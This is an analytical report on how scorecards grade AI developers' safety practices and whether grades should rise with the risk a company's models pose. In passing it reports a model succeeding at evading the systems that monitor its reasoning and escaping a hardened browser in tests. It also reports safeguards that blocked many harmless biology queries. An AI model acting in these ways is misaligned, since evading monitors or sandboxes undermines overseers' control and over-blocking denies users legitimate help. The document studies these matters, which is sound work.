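# Scoring AI developers' safety practices relative to the risk their systems pose

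## What a safety score for an AI developer measures

A safety score is an outside organisation's grade of how well an AI developer handles the dangers of the systems it builds. The graders look at the company's practices, including which tests it runs, how it guards its models, and who inside it can stop a release. Because companies build very different systems, practices that are more than enough for one company's models may be far too weak for another's. Whether grades should account for this is an open question, and the answer affects which companies pass.

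### Frontier developers and what they do about safety

Most of these scores concern frontier AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. That definition has no exact threshold, and what it covers changes whenever the best models improve. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. The law places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. Compute and revenue are both proxies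 for danger, and revenue is a poor one, because a company that earns $400 million can own a model as dangerous as that of a company that earns $600 million.

A safety practice is anything a developer does to find, reduce or govern the risks of its systems. Testing for dangerous capabilities is the natural place to start, since a developer can hardly guard against an ability it doesn't know its model has. OpenAI tested a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because the same flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and also found and used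 two flaws that were new to the software's maintainers. In a further expert-led test, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels of cyber ability in its policy.

Misuse safeguards stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, judged that its model Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how small automated systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model writes. When one detects a risky biology request, a less capable model answers instead.

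A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) published its plans for protecting its models' weights. More than one person would have to authorise access, access would be temporary, and the company would plant fake weights as traps for intruders.

Internal governance covers who makes decisions and who can object to them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated officer approves decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments. Staff who think the company is breaking the policy can report it anonymously, including to someone who doesn't answer to that officer.

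A safety score also measures disclosure, which is most informative to outsiders when the news is unwelcome. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, reported that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against human intentions, from "very low" to "low". A grader who deducts marks for such disclosures will discourage other companies from making them.

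### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Three versions of risk matter for scoring, and they are easier to distinguish using two chemical plants as an example than using AI models.

Suppose one British plant stores 1,000 tonnes of methanol, which burns, and another stores 30 tonnes of chlorine, a poisonous gas that can drift over a town. British law sets a lower-tier and an upper-tier threshold for each substance. In *Schedule 1 Dangerous substances*, these are 500 and 5,000 tonnes for methanol, and 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine. The chlorine plant is therefore an "upper tier" site and the methanol plant only "lower tier", even though the chlorine plant stores 3% as much by weight.

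Both plants must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, and both need a written prevention policy. The chlorine plant must also produce a detailed safety report, draw up and test an emergency plan, and give the local authority the information it needs to plan for a disaster that spreads beyond the site. *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, states the principle that "Where hazards are high, high standards will be required".

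Suppose that without safeguards each plant would have one major accident a century, and that the chlorine release would kill 200 people and the methanol fire 2. The inherent risk, meaning the risk with no safeguards in place, is then 2 expected deaths a year from the chlorine plant and 0.02 from the methanol plant. If the chlorine plant's safeguards prevent 99 accidents out of 100, its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, is 0.02 expected deaths a year. The methanol plant poses the same risk with no safeguards at all. A grader who looked only at safeguards would put the chlorine plant far ahead, while one who looked only at residual risk would call it a tie.

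The State of Tennessee's *Inherent vs. Residual Risk*, a guide for managers, pictures inherent risk as water above a filter and residual risk as the smaller pool below it. These terms come from corporate risk management, where the risk is often to the organisation itself. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a US government glossary entry, refers to "the risk to an entity". A safety score for an AI developer, by contrast, mainly concerns the risk to everyone else.

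Marginal risk is the risk something adds compared with a stated baseline. Suppose five plants near a town already store chlorine. A sixth adds almost nothing to the risk of theft, because a thief could already steal chlorine from the others. But the sixth plant could also leak, which adds to the risk the town already faces. Similarly, an AI model that gives criminals only what they can get from existing models adds little misuse risk, but that doesn't excuse harm the model might do by malfunctioning.

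A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison. OpenAI's policy, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), measures a model's help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing the same model with last month's releases would show a much smaller marginal risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

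In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, which illustrate the gap between inherent and residual risk unusually clearly. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a restricted set of users. The model's inherent risk is roughly the risk of giving everyone Mythos 5, and Fable 5's residual risk is the risk from whatever gets past its safeguards.

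How a company releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer control its use. METR notes that safeguards on deployment work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. If two companies trained equally capable models and ran identical tests on them, the one that published its weights would leave far more of the inherent risk in place.

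### Practice maturity

Practice maturity is how complete, documented and reliable a developer's safety practices are, regardless of the risk its models pose. It is the easiest thing for an outsider to grade, because much of it is written down. An outsider can measure completeness and documentation by counting what developers' frontier safety frameworks cover. These are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve covered deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, eleven covered the security of model weights, and only eight set conditions for halting development.

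Reliability is harder to see from outside. In its first year under its own policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders know about these lapses only because the company reported them. It judged that they posed minimal risk, which is probably true of the late tests. Weak testing is more serious, because a test that fails to draw out an ability can make a dangerous model look harmless.

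A company can have mature safety practices, such as immaculate records, whether its models are weak or too dangerous for any safeguard it has. Anthropic plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Checking compliance is sensible, but a company could pass such a review in the same year that its model caused a disaster.

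### Three standards for the same company

A grader who has gathered all this still needs a standard to compare it with. An absolute standard expects the same practices of every developer. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grade nine companies on "absolute performance standards". A peer-relative standard compares each developer with the others, like grading on a curve. A risk-relative standard expects more of developers whose systems pose more risk, which is how the law treats the two chemical plants.

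A company that leads the AI industry in safety practices can still fail a risk-relative standard. Such a company might test thoroughly, guard its model weights against criminals and publish what it finds. It would pass an absolute standard that requires those things, and it would easily pass a peer-relative standard because its rivals do less. But if its newest model can break into well-protected computer systems, hostile governments would want to steal it, and the company would fail the risk-relative standard if its security could not keep them out.

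A second company makes a model that is years behind the best and can do little harm, whoever uses it. The company runs a few basic tests and publishes a two-page policy. It fails the absolute standard and ranks near the bottom of its peer group. It passes the risk-relative standard, provided that somebody has good evidence that the model can do little harm. This condition matters because a company that does little testing also knows little about what its model can do.

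Peer comparison also has a weakness, because the ranking and grades would stay the same if every company cut its safety work by half next year.

A risk-relative grade can fall while a company's practices stay the same. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra; it had placed earlier models one level lower. OpenAI's safeguards were no worse than the day before, but a risk-relative standard would now have required stronger ones. OpenAI's own policy did require more, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. A grade based on an absolute standard would have stayed the same until the new safeguards were in place, and then risen.

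A scorecard could also combine these standards. The chemical rules do this by setting minimum requirements for every site they cover and adding duties for the most hazardous ones.

### Who reads the scores

People come to a safety score with different questions, and no single grade answers all of them.

Members of the public mostly want to know how likely a company's systems are to hurt them. This is the residual risk, and good paperwork is only indirect evidence of it. Customers are choosing between products, so a comparison with other developers is more useful to them. They also care how much safety measures interfere with their work. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work.

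For investors, the right sense of risk is the corporate one, risk to the company itself. They want to know whether an accident, a lawsuit or a new law could ruin it. Practice maturity gives them some evidence about that, because it shows whether management has control of the company's operations.

A regulator checks whether a company meets its legal duties. In California, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so part of the regulator's job is to compare a company's conduct with its own framework. The regulator will have limited help, because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill, according to the California State Assembly. A company can easily comply with a framework that requires little of it, so a score that measured practices against risk would give the regulator a standard that the company did not write.

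Employees already see much of what outsiders can't. Anthropic, for example, commits to sharing its full risk reports with at least 200 of its staff. But employees may lack an independent view of whether the company is doing enough, and Anthropic's policy states that outside reviewers' judgments should carry weight with employees as well as the public. An employee deciding whether to stay at a company or report it needs to know how far, if at all, its practices fall short of what its risk requires. An employee at the industry leader described above couldn't learn this from the company's high rank.

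### Three questions to settle

Anyone who designs a safety score first has to decide whether to hold all developers to the same standard, compare them with their peers, judge them relative to the risk their systems pose, or combine these approaches. The case for taking risk into account looks strong for chemicals such as chlorine and methanol, whose hazard can be measured by weight. It is less obvious for AI, whose hazard can't be measured that way.

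To produce a risk-relative score, somebody must estimate the risk, decide which safeguards it calls for, and grade the developer by comparing its actual safeguards with those. Each step needs evidence that the developer largely controls.

The last question is whether too much precaution should count against a developer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would block many harmless ones. In August 2026 it narrowed the block and cut the number of biology-related requests it diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The first version may have been the right precaution for a new and poorly understood danger. But part of it may have been excess precaution, meaning safeguards or restraint beyond what the risk requires, which gave students and patients worse answers. The first version would score higher under an absolute standard that rewards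 every additional safeguard, but could score the same or lower under a risk-relative standard.

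## How current scorecards grade developers

Most scorecards for AI developers apply one standard to every company, whatever its models can do. They differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some graders read only a company's published safety policy, while others add test results, news reports and the company's answers to a questionnaire. Both the choice of evidence and the way graders combine the points affect the ranking.

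### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers more ground than most scorecards. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications but also from news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. They sorted this evidence into grading sheets for seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

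Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise, and could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who agreed or from a split between B and D.

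Weighting the domains equally gives some indicators much more influence than others. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, but each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighed the indicators evenly within each domain, an existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey | Published the flagship model's weights |
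|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | Yes |

All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that didn't. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit, so the score partly measures how willing a company is to talk to the graders. The gap also arises partly because companies with good practices have more reason to describe them.

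Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research on controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. On risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute reports that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

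The danger of a company's models mostly affects whether the institute grades the company. Staff choose companies largely by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company on the list, so the regional rule alone would have required including it or another European developer. The institute wants reviewers to hold all the selected companies to the same expectations, regardless of size or location.

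The wording of the scale still lets danger affect the grades. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute tells reviewers that an A means state-of-the-art evaluations and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible assessment and "serious harm uncontrolled". A company with excellent tests doesn't meet the literal description of an A if its model can break into computer systems. If a company has no tests but its model is weak, it meets only half the description of an F, and no other grade describes it any better. Reviewers have to choose which half of the description to follow, and nothing ensures that they all choose the same one.

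The grading sheets can also leave out a company's most dangerous model. Anthropic's risk-assessment sheet covers Opus 4.7. Anthropic said this model was less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already built but not released to the public. Reviewers may well have had Mythos in mind, since the Index's introduction describes the model's ability to find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, but the evidence they were given on dangerous capabilities was mainly about Opus 4.7.

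### Mistral's objection

Mistral was new to the Index and came last. Asked about this by the news agency AFP, the company replied that the Index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral makes open-weight models. (The AFP story swaps the ranks of Z.ai and DeepSeek; the table above follows the Index.)

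The objection is worth testing against the indicators themselves. Some of them assume that a developer keeps control of its model after release, which Mistral doesn't. Others make sense only for a highly capable model. A rough sorting of all 37 looks like this:

| What the indicator assumes | Indicators |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the model after release (5) | Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; bug bounties; publishing system prompts; risk treatment |
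| The model is highly capable, or soon will be (9) | Human uplift trials; independent review of safety evaluations; external testing before release; all four existential-safety indicators; the 2024 Seoul safety commitments; leaders' openness about extreme risks |
| Neither (23) | Dangerous-capability tests and how thoroughly they draw out a model's abilities; four sets of safety benchmarks; privacy; incidents; military use; risk identification, thresholds and governance; company structure; three indicators on whistleblowing; publishing how the model should behave; G7 reporting; the EU code of practice; the survey; a statement on superintelligence; incident reporting; engagement with regulation |

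Mistral's complaint is strongest on fine-tuning (training a finished model further). Reviewers check whether users can remove a model's safeguards this way. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the flagship models of any of the three companies that publish their weights. A closed company can score well here just by keeping its weights private. This is hard on open developers, but it reflects a real difference, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. How many marks a developer should lose for this depends on how much harm the stripped model could do, which the indicator doesn't measure.

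Watermarks and bug bounties work less well for open models. Google marks AI-written text by steering the model's choice of words, but someone running their own copy of an open model could switch off such a system. If a bounty hunter finds a flaw, the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. But Mistral also runs its own chat service and sells access to its models, and it could use both watermarks and bug bounties there. It could also publish the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their weights and still get credit for watermarking, because Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content.

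Risk treatment includes containing the model and monitoring its use, and publishing the weights makes much of both impossible. But the privacy indicator favours open developers because it gives credit for letting people run powerful models on their own machines.

Several indicators that assume a capable model did Mistral little harm relative to its rivals, because none of the companies had run an uplift trial on a flagship model or commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. The companies did differ on external testing. On that subject, the Future of Life Institute quotes the EU's code of practice, which exempts a developer from outside evaluation if its model is already proven to be as safe as one that has passed. Such an exemption would suit a company with a weak model.

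Mistral would need evidence to claim that its flagship model, Large 3, poses little risk. The grading sheets show no published evaluation of the model for any of the listed dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Large 3 may well be harmless, but outsiders can't tell from that record. Testing before release matters more for open models, because a developer can't recall one after discovering a problem.

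Mistral did badly on many indicators that would be reasonable for any developer. On AIR-Bench, which measures the share of inappropriate requests a model refuses, it scored 0.40, while the next-lowest score was 0.77. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure, and lying is as bad for users of an open model as for users of a closed one. On that test, where lower is better, Mistral scored 58.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 9.9.

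Mistral's average of 0.67 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests, was the lowest of the eight companies with scores, in large part because it scored 0.14 on a test of social bias. Google's Gemini scored zero on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 excludes that score, presumably because something went wrong with the run. Excluding the test for every company would raise Mistral's average to about 0.80, ahead of Z.ai's.

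Openness also doesn't stop a company from protecting whistleblowers or answering a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his team had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral also voluntarily promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so it can't easily argue that such a document doesn't suit its approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral among six companies that made the promise and hadn't kept it.

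Mistral has a fair complaint about a handful of indicators, but they don't explain its grade. Removing the existential-safety domain would raise its score from 0.33 to at most 0.40, which is still an F. Z.ai, which also publishes the weights of its flagship model, came fifth with 0.88.

### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, grades a much narrower body of evidence. In its study, Stelling and colleagues read only the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. They graded these against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them.

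A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than vague language such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four areas equal weight in the total. They published a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see exactly where. Readers can't do this with the Index's grades, which are confidential.

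The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the study discloses.

Stelling and colleagues, who call their benchmark "aspirational", calculate a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion. This company would score 54%, three times the median, by adopting only what other companies had already put in writing. The result partly answers an objection AI companies could raise, that no young industry would do well by the standards of nuclear power.

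The ceiling also shows the difference between what companies decline to do and what nobody has worked out yet. For governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median score is 20%, so good examples exist that most companies haven't followed. For risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it is willing to accept, which makes it hard to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient.

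Stelling and colleagues use the same criteria for Cohere as for OpenAI, so the standard is no higher for a more dangerous model. However, some of the criteria reward companies for committing to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The graders look for pairs of thresholds, one for a measured level of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards that must then be in place. They also look for a promise to pause if the company can't meet the second threshold. A company with a weak model could score well on these criteria by writing down what it would do if a later model became dangerous, whether or not its current safeguards met its own thresholds.

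The ranking leaves out companies that haven't published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai promised frameworks but never published them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised one. As a result, Cohere, which published a thin framework, ranks last, while these four companies get no score. The Index avoids this problem by giving low grades for a missing framework.

The study graded Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company rewrote it in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the percentages above are best read as a record of companies' 2025 promises.

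### AI Lab Watch, the Transparency Index and AILuminate

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, looks at companies' frameworks and the other things they do to avert catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so these scores don't reflect anything the companies did in 2026. This matters most for Meta, which has since published a longer framework and a detailed safety report on its model Muse Spark.

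Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, grades what developers disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute describes the first two editions as a baseline for transparency across the industry. Disclosure is easier to check than safety because a grader only has to establish whether the information is public. But most readers want to know more about safety than disclosure, and a developer could earn full marks for disclosing that it had built a dangerous model without safeguards.

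AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a model's answers to hazardous prompts. It bases most of its grades on comparison with reference models, an example of grading against peers. If the reference models give 4 unsafe answers in every 100, a new model that gives 2 looks good. If the reference models later improve to 1 in 100, the same model looks bad even though its answers haven't changed. Such a scale adjusts as the industry changes, without anyone having to decide how many unsafe answers are acceptable.

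The results depend heavily on how hard testers try to get unsafe answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse when prompts were designed to get around its safeguards. The normal-use result may be the relevant one for ordinary customers, but a score for catastrophic risk should give more weight to the other result, because someone planning an attack will try to get around the safeguards. Neither result accounts for how useful an unsafe answer would be, so a vague, inaccurate answer about making a weapon can count as much as a correct one.

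### Why the rankings differ

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both the Index and SaferAI's study. The scorecards agree less on the order below them, most clearly for Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead, by 21% to 20%, while the Index and AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead.

Much of the disagreement arises because graders read different material. Meta's framework describes concrete ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In a study that grades frameworks alone, Meta gets credit for being more specific. AI Lab Watch and the Index also count safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models, and Google has more of both.

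The Index also grades developers on current harms. Meta got a D-, and one reviewer cited a jury's $375 million finding against it over child safety. No framework contains this kind of evidence.

Meta's one-point lead over Google in SaferAI's ratings is also too small to rely on much. SaferAI weights its four areas equally. Google leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, and Meta leads in the other three. If risk treatment counted double, Google would lead overall by 21.8% to 21.0%. Someone who thinks safeguards matter more than scenarios could reasonably choose those weights.

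Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Index gave Google a C and Meta a C- on frameworks alone. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain, but its reviewers read newer frameworks and could set their own weights. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Agreement among these scorecards is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

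These differences have little to do with risk. Google and Meta could swap places on any of the lists without either company's models becoming more or less dangerous.

### What companies write and what they do

Companies do not always keep the commitments in their safety frameworks. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing its evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. The final version, published the month after the model's release, omitted those thresholds, so a grader who read only that version would not learn that they had existed or that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

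A company can also score well for a procedure whose details make it ineffective. Stelling and colleagues check whether a company has set capability thresholds, but it could set them so high that a dangerous model stays below them. Similarly, it could hire an outside auditor who knows little about AI. A score can also be unfairly low, since a company may do more in private than it writes down, although Stelling and colleagues think companies ought to publish these practices anyway.

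Outsiders can't observe some of the most important safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. The Index therefore has no indicator for weight security, which would be a serious gap in any score that takes risk into account. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

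Benchmarks measure conduct more directly, but only in the situations they test. Grok 4.3 scored 0.87 on HELM Safety, the same as Google's Gemini. But according to a Bloomberg report that the Future of Life Institute cites, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised or "nudified" images an hour on X during one day in early January. HELM Safety tests written answers, so it couldn't have detected this. The reviewers saw both pieces of evidence and gave xAI an F for current harms, which is a good argument for letting people use their judgment to override a benchmark score.

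Decisions by individual managers are even harder to grade. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged one user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said the account hadn't met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. A grader can check whether a company has a threshold for calling the police, but would struggle to know before a disaster whether it is set correctly.

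The Index's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down because it was actively enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. For that, a buyer would do better with direct tests of behaviour. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a tracker of how leading models behave when they act on their own. It found large differences between models, and open-weight models did worst. But tests of a model reveal little about the company behind it, such as whether anyone there could stop a release.

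Audits could close part of the gap. Starting in 2028 at the earliest, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the state's requirements for their frameworks. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. A scorecard could then use the auditor's findings instead of the company's own word, but only on compliance with those requirements.

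### Whether scorecards change behaviour

Customers, employees and legislators read scorecards too, so they would be worth having even if companies ignored them. But their publishers also hope that companies will respond. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. They also warn that a company might write strong commitments for the sake of its reputation and then not keep them.

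The Index's own grades show little sign of a large effect. Eight of the nine companies were graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026. Only Meta's grade improved, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and the other three stayed the same. xAI also stopped answering the survey, which it had done for every earlier edition. The comparison is rough because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions, and reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more powerful. The grades might also have fallen further without the Index.

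Meta's improvement is the best candidate for a case where a scorecard worked, but it has other possible causes. Reviewers noticed a change in the company's attitude to advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership. Legal deadlines were also approaching in the United States and Europe, and the threat of fines is a more obvious motive than a D grade. The Future of Life Institute mentions these deadlines when it describes the fuller frameworks that Meta and four other companies had published.

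The reviewers care a great deal about commitments to pause, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped theirs. Companies seem to respond faster to public disasters than to grades. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and promised Canadian law enforcement a direct contact.

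Stelling and colleagues published a specific suggestion for improvement with each of their 780 scores. Researchers could get better evidence of whether grades influence companies by checking which suggestions companies later adopted and comparing those changes with changes in areas that no scorecard covers. If companies mostly adopted the suggestions that no law required of them, that would be a fairly good sign that the grades had influenced them.

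## Choosing between one standard for all and a standard that rises with risk

If companies respond to grades, the choice of standard affects what they spend money on. A company with a weak model can raise its grade under an absolute standard by adding safeguards that protect almost nobody, while under a risk-relative standard a company can raise its grade by persuading the grader that its model is weak, whether or not it is.

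Many developers already apply a kind of risk-relative standard to themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how their frontier safety frameworks rely on "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must respond in a way it has set out beforehand. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains models, sorts its models into five risk levels. At the lowest two, engineers only have to document their test results. At the fourth, they need a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval, and at the fifth an independent committee has to approve the assessment. (NVIDIA's example of an independent committee is its own AI ethics committee.)

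GovAI, an outside group that researches AI governance, has asked for something similar. In comments on draft US guidance, it recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

### Safeguards that cost more than they prevent

The simplest argument for a risk-relative standard is about cost:

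1. A grader should expect a safeguard only where the harm it prevents outweighs its cost.
2. On a weak model, many safeguards prevent very little harm but still cost money and get in users' way.
3. Therefore, a grader should not expect those safeguards from the developer of a weak model.

Suppose checking customers' identities costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents half the harm from misuse. The checks are worthwhile only if misuse would otherwise do more than $2 million of harm a year. Below that level, a scorecard that deducts marks for skipping the checks pushes the developer to waste money.

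This argument depends on knowing that the model is weak. If the developer has hardly tested it, there might be a 1 in 20 chance that misuse would do $100 million of harm a year. The expected harm would be at least $5 million a year, which would make the checks worthwhile. A developer that hasn't tested its model doesn't qualify for the lower standard. It can qualify by testing, which may well cost less than the safeguards it would avoid.

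Small companies can also object that safeguards are too burdensome, however capable their models are. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), relays one person's worry that meeting the security requirements could occupy a startup's whole team of 30 and halt its research. That would be a serious burden, but the startups in question were at the frontier of AI, and a small staff doesn't make a model less dangerous.

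A related argument is that money and skilled staff are limited and prevent more harm in some places than in others, so a standard should direct them to where they prevent the most. This is ordinary risk management: *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists proportionality among the field's key principles and mentions ranking risk-reduction efforts as a way to allocate resources.

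The argument works well inside one company, where an engineer who spends a week on an unnecessary filter can't spend it testing the next model. It is much weaker between companies, because money that Mistral saves on security doesn't go towards protecting Anthropic's models. It also applies to graders, who could spend more of their limited time on the developers whose systems pose the most risk.

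Painter also makes a political case for thresholds: they let people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous agree on what to do. Those who think the danger is far off, or nonsense, have little to object to, because the policy will require nothing if they are right. He adds that in his experience these policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff now, because managers realise that missing safeguards could one day delay a new model. This somewhat weakens his first claim, since a sceptic could object to a policy that makes companies hire people today.

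### High grades for a dangerous company

The next argument for a risk-relative standard is that an absolute grade can make the industry leader look safer than it is. An absolute grade measures practices, and a company's models can become dangerous faster than its practices improve, so its grade can go up in a year when the public becomes less safe. When AI Lab Watch launched, one reader warned in the online discussion that a company could rank first on the scorecard and still cause a catastrophe.

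A grader can avoid inflated scores by setting a very high absolute standard. Stelling and colleagues did this in SaferAI's study, where the best company scored 34%. But a standard high enough for the most dangerous models makes low scores hard to interpret. Cohere's 8% could reflect recklessness or models that need few safeguards, and these explanations call for very different reactions.

It's also hard to say what full marks on such a scale would mean. In the discussion of AI Lab Watch's second version, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the site's author called its numbers "much better than nothing", and a reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. A score of 100% might mean that a company does everything anyone has thought of, or that it does enough to make its models safe. On a risk-relative scale, it would have the clearer meaning that the company's practices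 match its risk, though someone would still have to work out which practices a given level of risk requires.

### Comparing companies with each other and with other industries

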